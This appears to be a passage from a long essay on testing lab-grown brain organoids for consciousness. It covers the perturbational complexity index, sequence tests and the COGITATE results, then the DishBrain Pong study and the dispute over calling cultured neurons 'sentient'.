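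On Seth's view, it matters what the connection does for the living part. Moving a virtual pole doesn't affect whether the neurons survive. A loop in which their firing controlled their own supply of oxygen and nutrients would be closer to the regulation he has in mind, though still far simpler than a brain regulating a body. Engineers might build one just to keep cultures alive longer with less attention from staff. Such a system would deserve more scrutiny than a culture that plays a harder video game, and the same amount whether its neurons came from a human or a mouse.

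## Tests for consciousness in neural tissue

An organoid cannot report what it feels, and on its own it has no behavior that would show this, so the evidence has to come from its electrical activity. Researchers have compared organoids' electrical rhythms with those of a human brain. They could also stimulate the tissue with a pulse and measure how complex the response is, or repeat a pattern of pulses and see whether the tissue reacts when the pattern changes. Each method needs a reason to connect the activity with experience, because neurons can do a great deal without any experience occurring.

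### Rhythms like those of premature babies

*Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development* (Trujillo, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes the ten months of weekly recordings that worried Birch. The cortical organoids sat on multielectrode arrays with 64 electrodes per well. At two months the neurons fired together in bursts about once every 20 seconds, at almost regular intervals. From four months each burst had a second peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after the first, and the activity within a burst began to pulse two or three times a second. By ten months the gaps between bursts were about as irregular as the gaps between random events.

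The researchers used drugs to confirm that ordinary signalling between neurons produced these patterns. Blocking glutamate, the main chemical that excites neurons, stopped the bursts. When they blocked GABA, the main chemical that inhibits neurons, the bursts continued but lost their faster pulse.

For the comparison with babies, Trujillo and colleagues used 101 published EEG recordings from 39 premature infants, aged 24 to 38 weeks counted from the mother's last period. The dataset described each recording by 23 features. They kept 12, mostly about the timing of bursts, because an EEG records through the skull, while the electrodes used on organoids touch the tissue directly. Some of these features matched better than others. The number of bursts per hour was similar in babies and organoids and rose with age in both, but the typical length of a burst differed.

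The statistical model, trained only on data from the babies, tracked the age of organoids past 25 weeks but failed with mouse cultures, flat cultures of human neurons, and cultures made from the brains of human fetuses. Because the fetal cells came from human brains, the last failure suggests that the model responds to how bursting changes in tissue with a certain arrangement.

The main problem with treating the match as evidence of experience is that nobody knows what the babies were experiencing. If it is uncertain whether a baby at 28 weeks is conscious, an organoid's resemblance to that baby is at least as uncertain as evidence of consciousness. The organoids' activity isn't good evidence of unconsciousness either. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute likened it to burst suppression, an alternation of bursts and near-silence that doctors see in adults under deep anaesthesia and in some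 comas, but premature babies normally produce a similar pattern.

Healthy adults can't help, because their EEGs have no such bursts for the model to measure. Nobody who could describe an experience can therefore serve as a check on it. Trujillo and colleagues said plainly that they were not claiming the organoids worked like a full cortex. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a recent review, likewise treats such rhythms as immature and simplified network activity, not the equivalent of a developed circuit. Others were less sure what to think. When Alysson Muotri, who led the 2019 study, suggested that the firing patterns were as complex as a premature baby's, people did not know what to make of it, according to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*

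### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors have a better-tested method for patients who cannot respond. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013 as the perturbational complexity index. Instead of listening to the brain's own rhythms, they disturb it and measure the result:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse that makes the neurons in one patch of cortex fire. The researchers repeat this many times and average the responses.
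2. EEG electrodes across the scalp record how the activity spreads over the next third of a second or so, and software estimates where in the cortex it is.
3. The software turns the record into a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever the activity is clearly above its resting level, and a 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression program, similar to one that zips a computer file, counts how many new pieces it needs to rebuild the grid.
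5. The researchers divide this count by the number of pieces they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of 1s.

A single row of digits illustrates the fourth step. The program reads along the row and starts a new piece whenever it meets a string it cannot copy from earlier in the row. For example, 0101010101010101 needs three pieces (a 0, a 1, and an instruction to keep repeating them), while 0001101001000101 needs six.

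The fifth step is necessary because a grid with very few 1s compresses well whatever their arrangement. As a formula:

index = c × log₂(L) ÷ (L × H)

Here c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H measures how evenly the entries divide between 0s and 1s, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 for an even split. Suppose a grid covers 100 places at 100 moments and a fifth of its entries are 1s. Then L is 10,000 and H is about 0.72. A random grid with the same L and H would need about 543 pieces. If the real grid needs 250, the index is 0.46, a normal value for someone awake. If it needs 120, the index is 0.22, which is more typical of deep sleep.

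A brain scores low if the response to the pulse stays where it started, leaving most of the grid empty, or if the pulse sets off the same simple wave everywhere, making every row look alike. It scores high only if distant areas respond in different ways.

The index is well validated by the standards of this field. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested it on 150 people who could report what they had experienced, either at the time or afterwards. Some were awake, including people with brain injuries. Others were asleep or under anaesthetic, and the researchers counted them as conscious if they later reported a dream. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Among patients who could not give reports, 36 of the 38 who showed small but definite signs of awareness scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of the 43 who showed no signs. Boly (2026), in *Human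 consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, says the index is now moving towards clinical use.

Those nine patients may have been conscious without being able to show it, which is what the index was designed to detect, or the index may have been wrong about them. The first explanation is reasonable because the index had classified 150 people correctly and the nine patients had human brains much like theirs.

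The index grew out of integrated information theory, which starts from two features of experience. An experience is unified, since a person sees a red ball rather than redness and roundness separately, and specific, since it differs from countless other experiences the person might have had. According to the theory, a conscious system must therefore be connected enough to act as one thing and varied enough to be in many different states. The resulting quantity, phi, is roughly how much more the whole system determines about its own past and future than its parts would if they were cut apart.

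Nobody can calculate phi for a brain, or even for an organoid. An exact calculation compares the system with the different ways of dividing it, and the number of ways to split the 10,000 neurons of an organoid from the Braille study into two groups has more than 3,000 digits. The complexity index is a practical substitute that measures connection and variety together. Its success doesn't prove integrated information theory, because supporters of global workspace theory would also expect a conscious brain to pass signals widely and in complicated ways.

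### Why the cut-off may not work in a dish

Researchers could easily apply the same steps to an organoid, using electrodes instead of the coil and scalp recording, but it would be a mistake to compare the resulting number with 0.31.

One reason is that the formula works well only for long records. The index is supposed to run from 0 to about 1, but for the two sixteen-digit rows above, the formula gives about 1.6 for the irregular row and 0.75 for the one that alternates 0s and 1s. By the clinical cut-off, the alternating row would count as a sign of consciousness. A real recording from 64 electrodes has thousands of entries, so the error would be much smaller, but it would still depend on how many electrodes and moments the researchers used.

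Organoids are also much smaller than brains. In a patient, the pulse starts in one patch of cortex and has to travel several centimetres through the brain's own connections to reach other patches. In an organoid half a millimetre across, the current from one electrode may directly excite neurons next to several other electrodes. A varied response would then show how the current spread and provide little evidence about whether the tissue works as a unit.

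The 0.31 threshold also doesn't follow from the theory. It is the value that separated conscious from unconscious people, and there is no equivalent group of conscious and unconscious organoids for working out a new one.

Experiments on slices of animal cortex come closest to testing the method at this scale. An undisturbed slice usually alternates slowly between activity and silence, as the cortex does in deep sleep. Mattia D'Andola and colleagues adapted the index to such slices in 2018 and found that drugs that reduced the silences made the responses to a pulse more complex. The index can therefore detect a real change in a few millimetres of tissue, but it can rise in a preparation that hardly anyone thinks is conscious. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) cites studies in which the index also changed between sleep and waking in rats and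 mice. These findings make the index more useful for comparing the same tissue at different times than for deciding whether it is conscious. An organoid whose responses were far more complex than those of a drugged slice would still deserve closer study.

Anaesthetics abolish consciousness in people, but an anaesthetic that simplified an organoid's activity would not show that the organoid had been conscious. Several common anaesthetics work by strengthening the effect of GABA, and Trujillo and colleagues found that drugs that mimic GABA silenced the bursts in their organoids. Such drugs have this effect on neurons whether or not the tissue is conscious.

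### Melloni and Dehaene's sequence tests

On 11 November 2026, the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene published a proposal for consciousness tests designed for organoids in a special issue of *Neuron*. According to *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler 2026), an announcement from the Ruhr University Bochum, Melloni does not think that present organoids are conscious. She considers it conceivable that future ones could be, given how fast the technology is moving, and wants the tests to be ready in advance.

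The scheme has eight tests of differing complexity, which use electrical pulses instead of sounds. 5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?*, a Russian news report, explains the principle with syllables. Someone repeatedly hears "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu". At first the brain only registers that the last sound differs from the others, which it can do without awareness. After several repetitions the listener knows that "bu" always follows four "ba"s. If the sequence then changes to "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", the listener notices, even though the last sound is the same as the four before it.

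The organoid version could use two electrodes, A and B. Researchers would deliver four pulses at A and one at B, and repeat this sequence enough times that the tissue could learn it. Then they would occasionally deliver all five pulses at A. A system that only compares each pulse with the previous one should respond less to this sequence than to the usual one, because the pulses all come from the same electrode, while a system that has learned the pattern should respond more.

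The researchers could then reverse the roles, making five pulses at A the usual sequence and four plus one the exception. This would let them compare the tissue's response to the same five pulses when they are routine and when they are rare. Any difference must come from what happened to the tissue beforehand.

The syllable example follows a test for patients that Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others introduced in 2009. They found that the brain reacted quickly to a different fifth sound, even in people who were paying attention to something else and in some patients who seemed unconscious. The reaction to a break in the learned pattern came later, spread across much more of the cortex, and appeared only in people who were aware of the pattern.

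Global workspace theory explains why the second reaction might matter. On this theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously, in many specialised processes running in parallel. Information becomes conscious by being broadcast, which also keeps it active and available for memory, planning and speech. To notice that a sequence has broken a rule, a brain has to hold the sequence in mind for several seconds and compare it with what it has learned, and on this theory the workspace does this kind of job. Dehaene and Naccache describe this approach as purely computational, so in principle tissue in a dish could qualify as conscious.

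An organoid could pass the easier tests without detecting novelty. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) reports that organoids' responses weaken when researchers stimulate them repeatedly. Four pulses at site A would weaken the connections around it, so a fifth pulse at site B, where the connections are still fresh, would produce a bigger response. The table shows what different results of a sequence test would mean.

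| Result | Explanation that needs no consciousness | Theory that would connect it with consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to a fifth pulse at a new electrode | The first four pulses tired the connections at the old one | None of the leading theories treats this as enough |
| Stronger response to five pulses at A when the tissue has learned to expect four and one | Unconscious memory of the pattern, or slightly less fatigue at A | Global workspace theory |
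| A burst at the moment when an expected pulse fails to arrive | A rhythm that carries on by itself | Theories on which experience consists of the brain's predictions, such as Seth's |
| No difference in any test | Weak pulses, badly placed electrodes, or too little practice | Counts against a workspace, but not against integrated information |

According to 5-tv.ru, the reaction to a missing pulse is especially important. Synaptic fatigue cannot explain a response to a pulse that never came, but an organoid's own rhythm might. Trujillo's organoids produced a second peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after the start of a burst, so if the pulses came 400 milliseconds apart, the second peak after the fourth pulse could arrive when the fifth was due. Researchers could rule this out by changing the interval and seeing whether the timing of the response changed with it.

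In 2007, Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and colleagues flashed lights at a steady rate onto retinas removed from salamanders and mice. When the flashes stopped, cells in the retina fired at about the time the next flash was due, and when the researchers changed the rate, the timing shifted to match. This makes a response to a missing event hard to use as a test for consciousness, since an isolated retina can apparently register one and nobody proposes to protect retinas.

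Detecting a break in a learned pattern is a more demanding test, but the evidence that it requires consciousness is disputed. Athina Tzovara and colleagues played patterned sound sequences to 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, many of them sedated and cooled. In ten patients, they could tell from the EEG whether the patient had just heard the usual sequence or the rare one. Naccache and others replied that the patients' brains may have been detecting a simpler statistical difference. If a damaged and sedated brain can detect a broken pattern without awareness, an organoid might be able to as well.

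Failing the test would be no more decisive. When Melanie Strauss, Dehaene and colleagues ran it on sleeping volunteers in 2015, the late reaction to broken patterns disappeared, even during REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. Someone having a nightmare would therefore probably fail. A conscious organoid, if one ever exists, might be more like a dreamer than an attentive volunteer, since it too would be cut off from the world.

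Melloni and Dehaene's scheme seems to allow for some of this. 5-tv.ru reports that an organoid with the right reactions in several tests would justify further study, and that the researchers do not claim organoids can think or feel. On that reading, the scheme is a sensible way to find out how complicated an organoid's processing has become. It would test for consciousness only to the extent that workspace theory, or something like it, is true.

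### How unsettled the theories are

Supporters of the two theories behind these methods have tried to settle their dispute through a project called COGITATE. They agreed in advance on experiments whose results would count for one theory and against the other, and left neutral laboratories to run them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, the theories' main architects, are co-authors, and Melloni was one of the project's leaders.

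The 256 participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects and letters, each shown on a screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that activity in areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would hold information about what the person saw, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

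Both theories got some things right. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, and the researchers could read some of the picture's content from activity at the front. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony that integrated information theory required, and the burst of activity expected when the picture disappeared was mostly missing. Some details that people plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned, did not show up in the prefrontal cortex. *Rethinking consciousness* (Reiriz Martinez, 2025) summarises the results as a challenge to core assumptions of both theories.

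Neither theory has been ruled out, since its supporters can adjust the details or argue that the recordings missed the relevant activity. But careful work on 256 people who could report what they saw did not settle the choice between the theories, so a test that relies on either one is uncertain even before anyone applies it to an organoid. The disputed predictions were also about where activity occurs in a whole brain, and an organoid has no front and back in the relevant sense.

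The choice of theory matters a great deal for organoids, because they come closer to meeting the requirements of theories based on more local processing. Owen, Huang and Duclos (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, consider several theories separately, which is sensible because their requirements differ. A global workspace requires long-range connections between specialised areas, and a cortical organoid has neither. Integrated information requires only the right physical loops, however small. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), co-author Victor Lamme ties visual experience to feedback between neighbouring areas of the visual cortex, without any need for a broadcast to the rest of the brain.

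Hakwan Lau thinks there is a more basic problem than choosing between theories. In a *Neuron* paper described in The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?*, he and his team criticise a standard way of studying consciousness. Researchers show people a picture so briefly or faintly that they sometimes miss it, then compare brain activity when they see it and when they don't. But when people miss the picture, they also process it less well. For example, they are worse at saying what it was. The difference in brain activity may therefore reflect poorer processing rather than the lack of an experience.

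If Lau is right, this would matter more for testing organoids than for testing people. A marker of good processing works fairly well as a marker of consciousness in people because the two usually go together. Nobody knows whether they go together in cultured tissue, and the marker would flag any tissue that processed its inputs well, conscious or not. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) goes further, describing the science of consciousness as at an impasse and attributing this to the assumption that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations.

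### Checking a test against known cases

A pregnancy test can be checked on women already known to be pregnant and women known not to be. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and others explain in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) why it is so hard to validate a test for consciousness this way. Most existing tests are of limited use, and there are none for many of the groups that most need one. They name neural organoids as one of the developments that make the problem urgent. No organoid is known to be conscious, and although it is reasonable to presume that a very young one isn't, that hasn't been confirmed either.

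One way around this is to define consciousness as something measurable. *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, in The Scientist, reports that a panel of experts agreed unanimously that organoids are not conscious, using definitions that involve forming and keeping memories. The conclusion may well be true, but the definitions are a poor guide to it, because some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories and are obviously conscious. Conversely, the pole-balancing organoids from Santa Cruz kept some trace of their training for a few minutes, which is hardly a reason to think they felt anything.

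How much a test result should change our estimate depends on how often unconscious organoids pass the test, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives an organoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and it then passes a test that is right 95% of the time in both conscious and unconscious people. If the test is just as accurate in organoids, the chance rises to about 1 in 54, so the organoid is still probably not conscious. But if half of all unconscious organoids would pass because of tired connections or stray rhythms, the chance rises only to about 1 in 530. In the earlier example with the 100 mice, the organoids stopped being the kinder choice when their chance of being conscious reached about 1 in 480, so a committee might decide differently depending on the false-alarm rate.

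Passing several tests helps only if they would not all go wrong for the same reason. Passing two independent tests of this accuracy would raise the probability of consciousness from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4, but if the same echo could cause a false positive on both, passing two would be little better than passing one. This is a reason to combine sequence tests with a measure of complexity rather than rely on many versions of either.

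Laboratories could measure part of the false-alarm rate now by running the same tests on flat cultures, slices of animal cortex, isolated retinas and organoids a few weeks old. If these tissues passed as often as a mature assembloid, the assembloid's result would be very weak evidence that it was conscious. Measuring how often the tests miss consciousness is much harder, because it would require an organoid known to be conscious.

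Doctors can sometimes find evidence of consciousness in a patient without a known case for comparison. Scientific American describes unresponsive people whose motor areas became active when someone asked them to think about walking. This evidence is convincing because the patient must have understood the request and chosen to comply. An organoid cannot provide such evidence because it has no language with which to understand a request.

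The remaining option is to start with people who can report their experiences and move gradually to cases that differ more from them. Some children with severe epilepsy have an operation that disconnects most of one half of the cortex from the rest of the brain but keeps it alive by preserving its blood supply. The disconnected tissue is mature but cannot sense or act, so it is perhaps the nearest thing in a living person to a cortical organoid. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported recordings from ten of these children while they were awake. The disconnected side showed slow waves like those of deep sleep, up to three years after the operation. This suggests that it is unconscious, but the children cannot confirm this because they can report only what the other half experiences. An organoid differs much more from people who can report, because its cells are immature and it has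 never been part of anyone's brain.

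## The dispute over calling a dish of neurons sentient

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Neuron* in October 2022, reported that flat cultures of human and mouse neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Its definition of sentience did not involve feeling, and no test has shown that cultured neurons can feel anything. Thirty researchers nevertheless signed a letter of protest, and the two sides still disagree about whether scientists can safely give such a word a technical meaning.

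### The Pong experiment

Cortical Labs called the system DishBrain. The researchers grew a single layer of cortical neurons, derived from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a multielectrode array. Each culture had about 800,000 cells, according to the press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. Steve Potter's group had already reported in 2008 that cultured rat neurons could learn and behave in a goal-directed way, according to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*. Each DishBrain had thousands of electrodes, compared with dozens in Potter's dishes.

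The researchers connected each culture to the game in a closed loop:

1. Eight electrodes under one part of the culture conveyed the ball's position. The choice of electrode gave its height, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, gave its distance.
2. Software measured the firing in two other areas, the "motor regions". Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
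3. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable burst at once, at 100 Hz (100 pulses a second) for 100 milliseconds.
4. When the paddle missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation of 150 millivolts at 5 Hz for four seconds. The ball then set off again in a random direction.

The researchers fixed the motor regions beforehand, and the neurons were positioned randomly relative to them, so a culture had to reorganise its firing to play well.

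The feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-authored the paper. On this theory, living systems try to reduce "surprise", the gap between the signals they predict and the signals they receive. They can do this by improving their predictions or by acting on their surroundings to make the signals easier to predict. If neurons work this way, they should come to avoid missing the ball, because a miss brings unpredictable pulses.

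The main experiment ran for 399 sessions, 138 of them with human neurons and 101 with mouse neurons. The rest were controls. In some, the chip held only nutrient fluid, to test whether the pulses alone could produce good play. In others, cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In a third group, random noise moved a simulated paddle.

The researchers measured performance by average rally length, defined as the number of hits per miss, and compared the first five minutes of a session with the next fifteen. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved. In the later period, both the human and mouse cultures had longer rallies than every control group, and the human cultures did slightly better than the mouse cultures.

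The reported statistics imply that the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains for human cultures, and about 0.6 times for mouse cultures. If the gains followed a bell curve, about four in five human sessions and nearly three in four mouse sessions would have shown some improvement. The human figures look better than they should because those cultures began by playing worse than chips with no cells. The sessions also came from only 11 human and 9 mouse cultures. Repeated sessions with one culture are not independent evidence, so the result is probably less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

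Results on other measures were more mixed. Both kinds of culture missed fewer serves and had more long rallies as a session went on. But compared with the empty chips, mouse cultures did not miss significantly fewer serves, and human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies.

A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual stimulation after hits and misses. For others, the researchers replaced this stimulation with silence and then restarted the ball in a random direction. For a third group, a missed ball bounced and the game went on. Only the first group improved significantly over time, although the second group played better than the third later in the session. So information about the ball was not enough for learning, and the cultures' firing also had to have consequences they could detect.

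The reason the feedback worked is less clear. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science, told Scientific American that the neurons might have been responding to something about the signals other than their predictability. His doubt is reasonable because the pulses after a hit were also faster and stopped much sooner than those after a miss. Kagan and colleagues themselves note that rapid pulses could stabilise the connections between neurons and unpredictable ones could disrupt them, which would let a culture improve without preferring anything.

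Kagan and colleagues also found no robust improvement in the cultures' performance from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start learning again in each session. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh called the work robust but unsurprising. Neurons in a brain also change their firing in response to input, and she described the dishes' activity as "simple" circuit responses.

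### What the paper meant by sentience

Kagan and colleagues proposed that the cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The quoted words come from Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), who state explicitly in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* that by "sentience" they do not mean the capacity for subjective experience.

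Friston and colleagues begin with a mathematical way of separating a thing from its surroundings. They divide variables into those that describe the inside, those that describe the outside, and a "Markov blanket" of variables through which all influence between the two must pass. The blanket has a sensory part, which the inside does not directly influence, and an active part, which the outside does not directly influence. In the Pong experiment, the sensory part would roughly be the pulses that conveyed the ball's position, and the active part the firing that moved the paddle.

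By their definition, any system whose Markov blanket has a sensory part is sentient, because its internal states necessarily respond to that part. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* calls this a weak sense of sentience.

The Cortical Labs researchers had separated sentience from consciousness well before the letter of protest. In March 2022, in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues gave the example of people with blindsight, who can act on visual information while reporting no experience of seeing it. The example shows that a person can respond to something without consciously seeing it, but not that "sentience" is a good name for the response. The researchers also acknowledged that people use "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably in everyday speech, and warned that this could lead to the wrong ethical conclusion.

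Kagan and colleagues had used the title before that article, for a preprint in December 2021 that had no definition where the published paper gives one. They added the definition during peer review, before the criticism, but the public had already seen the title without it.

### The letter and the reply

Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) published their objections in *Neuron* the following March, in a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter and the other 28 signatories commented on it, according to its declaration. The letter describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists, which it defends as legitimate. It mainly disputes the paper's conclusion that a single layer of neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The objection therefore covers both adjectives and applies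 to the paper's argument as well as its title.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). The reply also answers charges that the researchers had no support for their terms, had oversold the work to create a media buzz, and had left out earlier research.

Kagan and colleagues say that they meant "sentience" to be "deflationary", that is, to mean less than people might expect. Researchers who work on the free energy principle use several everyday words this way. For example, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "surprise" measures how improbable something is. On this account, "sentience" is another such technical term and does not imply feeling, just as "surprise" does not imply being startled.

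The reply concedes that the introduction left out, for lack of space, work the critics had identified, and that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate. It proposes that papers include glossaries and that the field eventually agree on standard terms.

Both sides also cite how people reacted to the paper, but this does little to settle the dispute, because whether people liked the paper doesn't show how many misunderstood it. Balci and colleagues point to the hostility of scientists, while Kagan and colleagues say that less than 9% of the response was negative. The reaction of someone who was delighted to hear that cells in a dish could feel would count as positive, even though that person had misunderstood the paper.

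If "sentience" means responsiveness, the cultures had it, so the definition is a good defense against the charge that the claim was unsupported. It is a weaker defense against the charge of overselling, because a statement can be true in its author's sense and still mislead most readers.

### Would a thermostat count?

A thermostat would count as sentient on Friston and colleagues' definition. The temperature of the room is outside the thermostat's Markov blanket, the reading on the sensor is the sensory part of the blanket, and the switch that controls the boiler is the active part. The mechanism between the sensor and the switch responds to the sensor. Friston and colleagues say that anything that exists is defined by its Markov blanket, so the definition would also cover much less likely candidates than a thermostat.

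The DishBrain paper requires more of a system before calling its behavior sentient. The system must learn how its environment affects it and how its own actions affect its environment, and it must work out from what it senses when to act. An ordinary thermostat fails because it learns nothing. But some thermostats learn how fast a house warms up and when its owners usually come home, then turn on the heating in time. Such a thermostat arguably passes, and so does the Google DeepMind software that mastered Pong many years ago.

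Kagan and colleagues could consistently accept all this, since they never said that sentience in their sense involves feeling. Adamo (2016) made a similar point in *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?*, objecting that a narrow definition of consciousness that included insects would also include some self-navigating robots. That objection was more damaging because the definition was supposed to pick out beings with subjective experience.

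Kagan and colleagues could have left the word "sentience" out of the DishBrain paper without losing any of their findings. If responsiveness is enough for sentience, they did not need to train the cultures to establish that they were sentient, because a neuron that fires after a pulse has responded to it, whether or not it ever learns anything. If sentience requires learning to act on an environment, then "exhibit sentience" adds nothing to "learn" in the paper's title.

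### Can a definition inside a paper control its title?

Scientists often redefine ordinary words, usually without harm. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still does no work on it, but this definition doesn't affect how porters are paid. Redefining "sentience" is riskier because many people use the word to decide which beings can be harmed. If neurons in a dish were sentient in the ordinary sense, that would be a reason to consider stopping the experiment.

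Readers also often see a title without the rest of the paper, in a search result, a list of references or a news story. Someone who also read this paper's summary would still have found no explanation of the title's most contentious word, because the summary describes learning, goal-directed activity and synthetic biological intelligence but never mentions sentience.

Press coverage suggests that the risk was real. The AFP report that Medical Xpress (2022) carried opens by saying that the cells demonstrated "intelligent and sentient behavior". New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers* defined sentience as the capability to experience sensations or feelings, and said that here it referred to the neurons' apparent preference for predictable stimulation. It added that the word implies that something is having the experience. Friston and colleagues had ruled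 out this meaning. Two articles cannot show how most people understood the title, but New Atlas had interviewed Kagan at length and still gave the ordinary meaning.

Kagan can fairly say that he did not encourage this meaning when speaking to reporters. He told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness, and the press release refers only to "something that resembles intelligence". The company, Cortical Labs, was less careful. New Atlas observes that it "leaned in" to the idea of sentience in some of its advertising. It is also hard to see a deflationary meaning in a 2021 post, quoted in *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), in which the company called its creation "an entirely new mode of being" and compared the human mind to Promethean fire.

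Glossaries would help people who read the paper, including scientists from other fields, but not those who see only the title. Helping that second group would require choosing a different word.

### Might the random pulses hurt?

Milford and colleagues ask what the researchers' own theory implies about the experiment, and argue that the feedback used to train the neurons might be a form of suffering. Their worry does not rest on the paper's title, so replying that the paper uses "sentience" in a technical sense does not address it.

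Their argument starts from the free energy principle, which Kagan and colleagues used to design the training. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has extended the principle into a theory of feeling, partly in work with Friston. On this theory, rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. The DishBrain researchers made the cultures' input less predictable after each miss, so on this theory, missing the ball might have felt bad if the cultures were conscious.

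Milford and colleagues next apply four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks are necessary for suffering:

- **The system must be capable of conscious experience.** They doubt that DishBrain is, because they count about a million neurons in a culture, compared with nearly 100 billion in a human brain. They think a more complex successor might be.
- **It must have a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.** They leave this open, but think a rudimentary self-model is worth considering because the cultures adapted to their environment.
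- **It must have preferences that can be frustrated, so that the result feels bad.** Solms's theory would supply this if prediction errors are unpleasant.
- **It must be unable to distance itself from the bad state.** They see no reason to think that a culture could do so.

They conclude that there is no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but that the possibility is consistent with the researchers' own commitments. They do not call for a complete moratorium. Until there is some agreement on what consciousness is, how to measure it and how much suffering is acceptable, they want strict limits on the number and types of neurons in such experiments, on what researchers do with them, and on how long the experiments last.

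This argument is clever because it does not require the researchers to accept an outsider's theory of consciousness. But it attributes more to them than they accepted. Someone can use the free energy principle to predict how neurons will behave without believing that prediction errors feel like anything. The argument applies more strongly to Friston than to his co-authors, because he worked with Solms on the theory of feeling.

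Solms's theory also gives less support than Milford and colleagues suggest. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms connects feeling with homeostasis, the process that keeps the body's internal conditions within safe limits, and with the brainstem nuclei that carry it out. A layer of cortical neurons has no such nuclei and no body to regulate, so missing a virtual ball does not make it hungry or cold. Under the full theory, the culture's uncertainty about the ball might not feel unpleasant.

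The experiment's own data complicate matters further. Kagan and colleagues measured how unpredictable the cultures' firing was, as a rough stand-in for surprise. Unpredictability rose after the random pulses, as they had expected, but after they adjusted for the amount of firing, it was higher still in cultures that got silence instead. Without that adjustment, it was higher in cultures at rest than in cultures playing the game, even when the playing cultures had just missed.

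If unpredictable firing felt bad, silence would be worse than the random pulses, and leaving a culture alone might be worse than making it play. Milford and colleagues could reply that the measure is too crude to track what a culture might feel. That may well be true, but then nobody has measured the quantity that is supposed to feel bad, and a laboratory that wanted to be kind to its cultures would not know whether to change the pulses, remove them or leave the neurons alone.

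The argument is therefore weak evidence that DishBrain suffered, but it is more useful as a warning about experimental design. Researchers who train neurons by giving them something to avoid should ask what their theory implies about whether the neurons could suffer from it, particularly if they plan to use larger and more complex cultures.

### Cortical Labs since DishBrain

Kagan told New Atlas in 2023 that the company had already dropped the name DishBrain. He thought its systems were very unlikely to become conscious, but said that if they did, people would have to decide whether experimenting on them was acceptable, as they do with animals. He also complained that the technology was almost impossible to discuss because nobody could agree on what "conscious" and "sentient" meant.

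Some of the company's academic work now deals with consciousness. Kagan and his colleagues tested "criticality", a balance between order and chaos in neural activity that some people had proposed as a marker of consciousness. Cultures showed it strongly while playing Pong. Kagan concluded that it reflects how a complex system behaves in a structured environment and does not indicate consciousness. The University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?* describes later research with Kagan that aims to test such measures in simple cultures first, and to identify when a system might develop "morally relevant states". That phrase is clumsier than "sentience", but readers are much less likely to take it as a claim that the cells already feel something.

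The company's advertising has changed too. In October 2026, the Cortical Labs home page did not mention sentience. It offered a "code deployable biological computer", promised "actual intelligence", and linked to a letter and a survey about terminology. But the company also wrote there that the neurons "taught themselves" to play Pong, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because the researchers chose the feedback and cultures without it did not learn.

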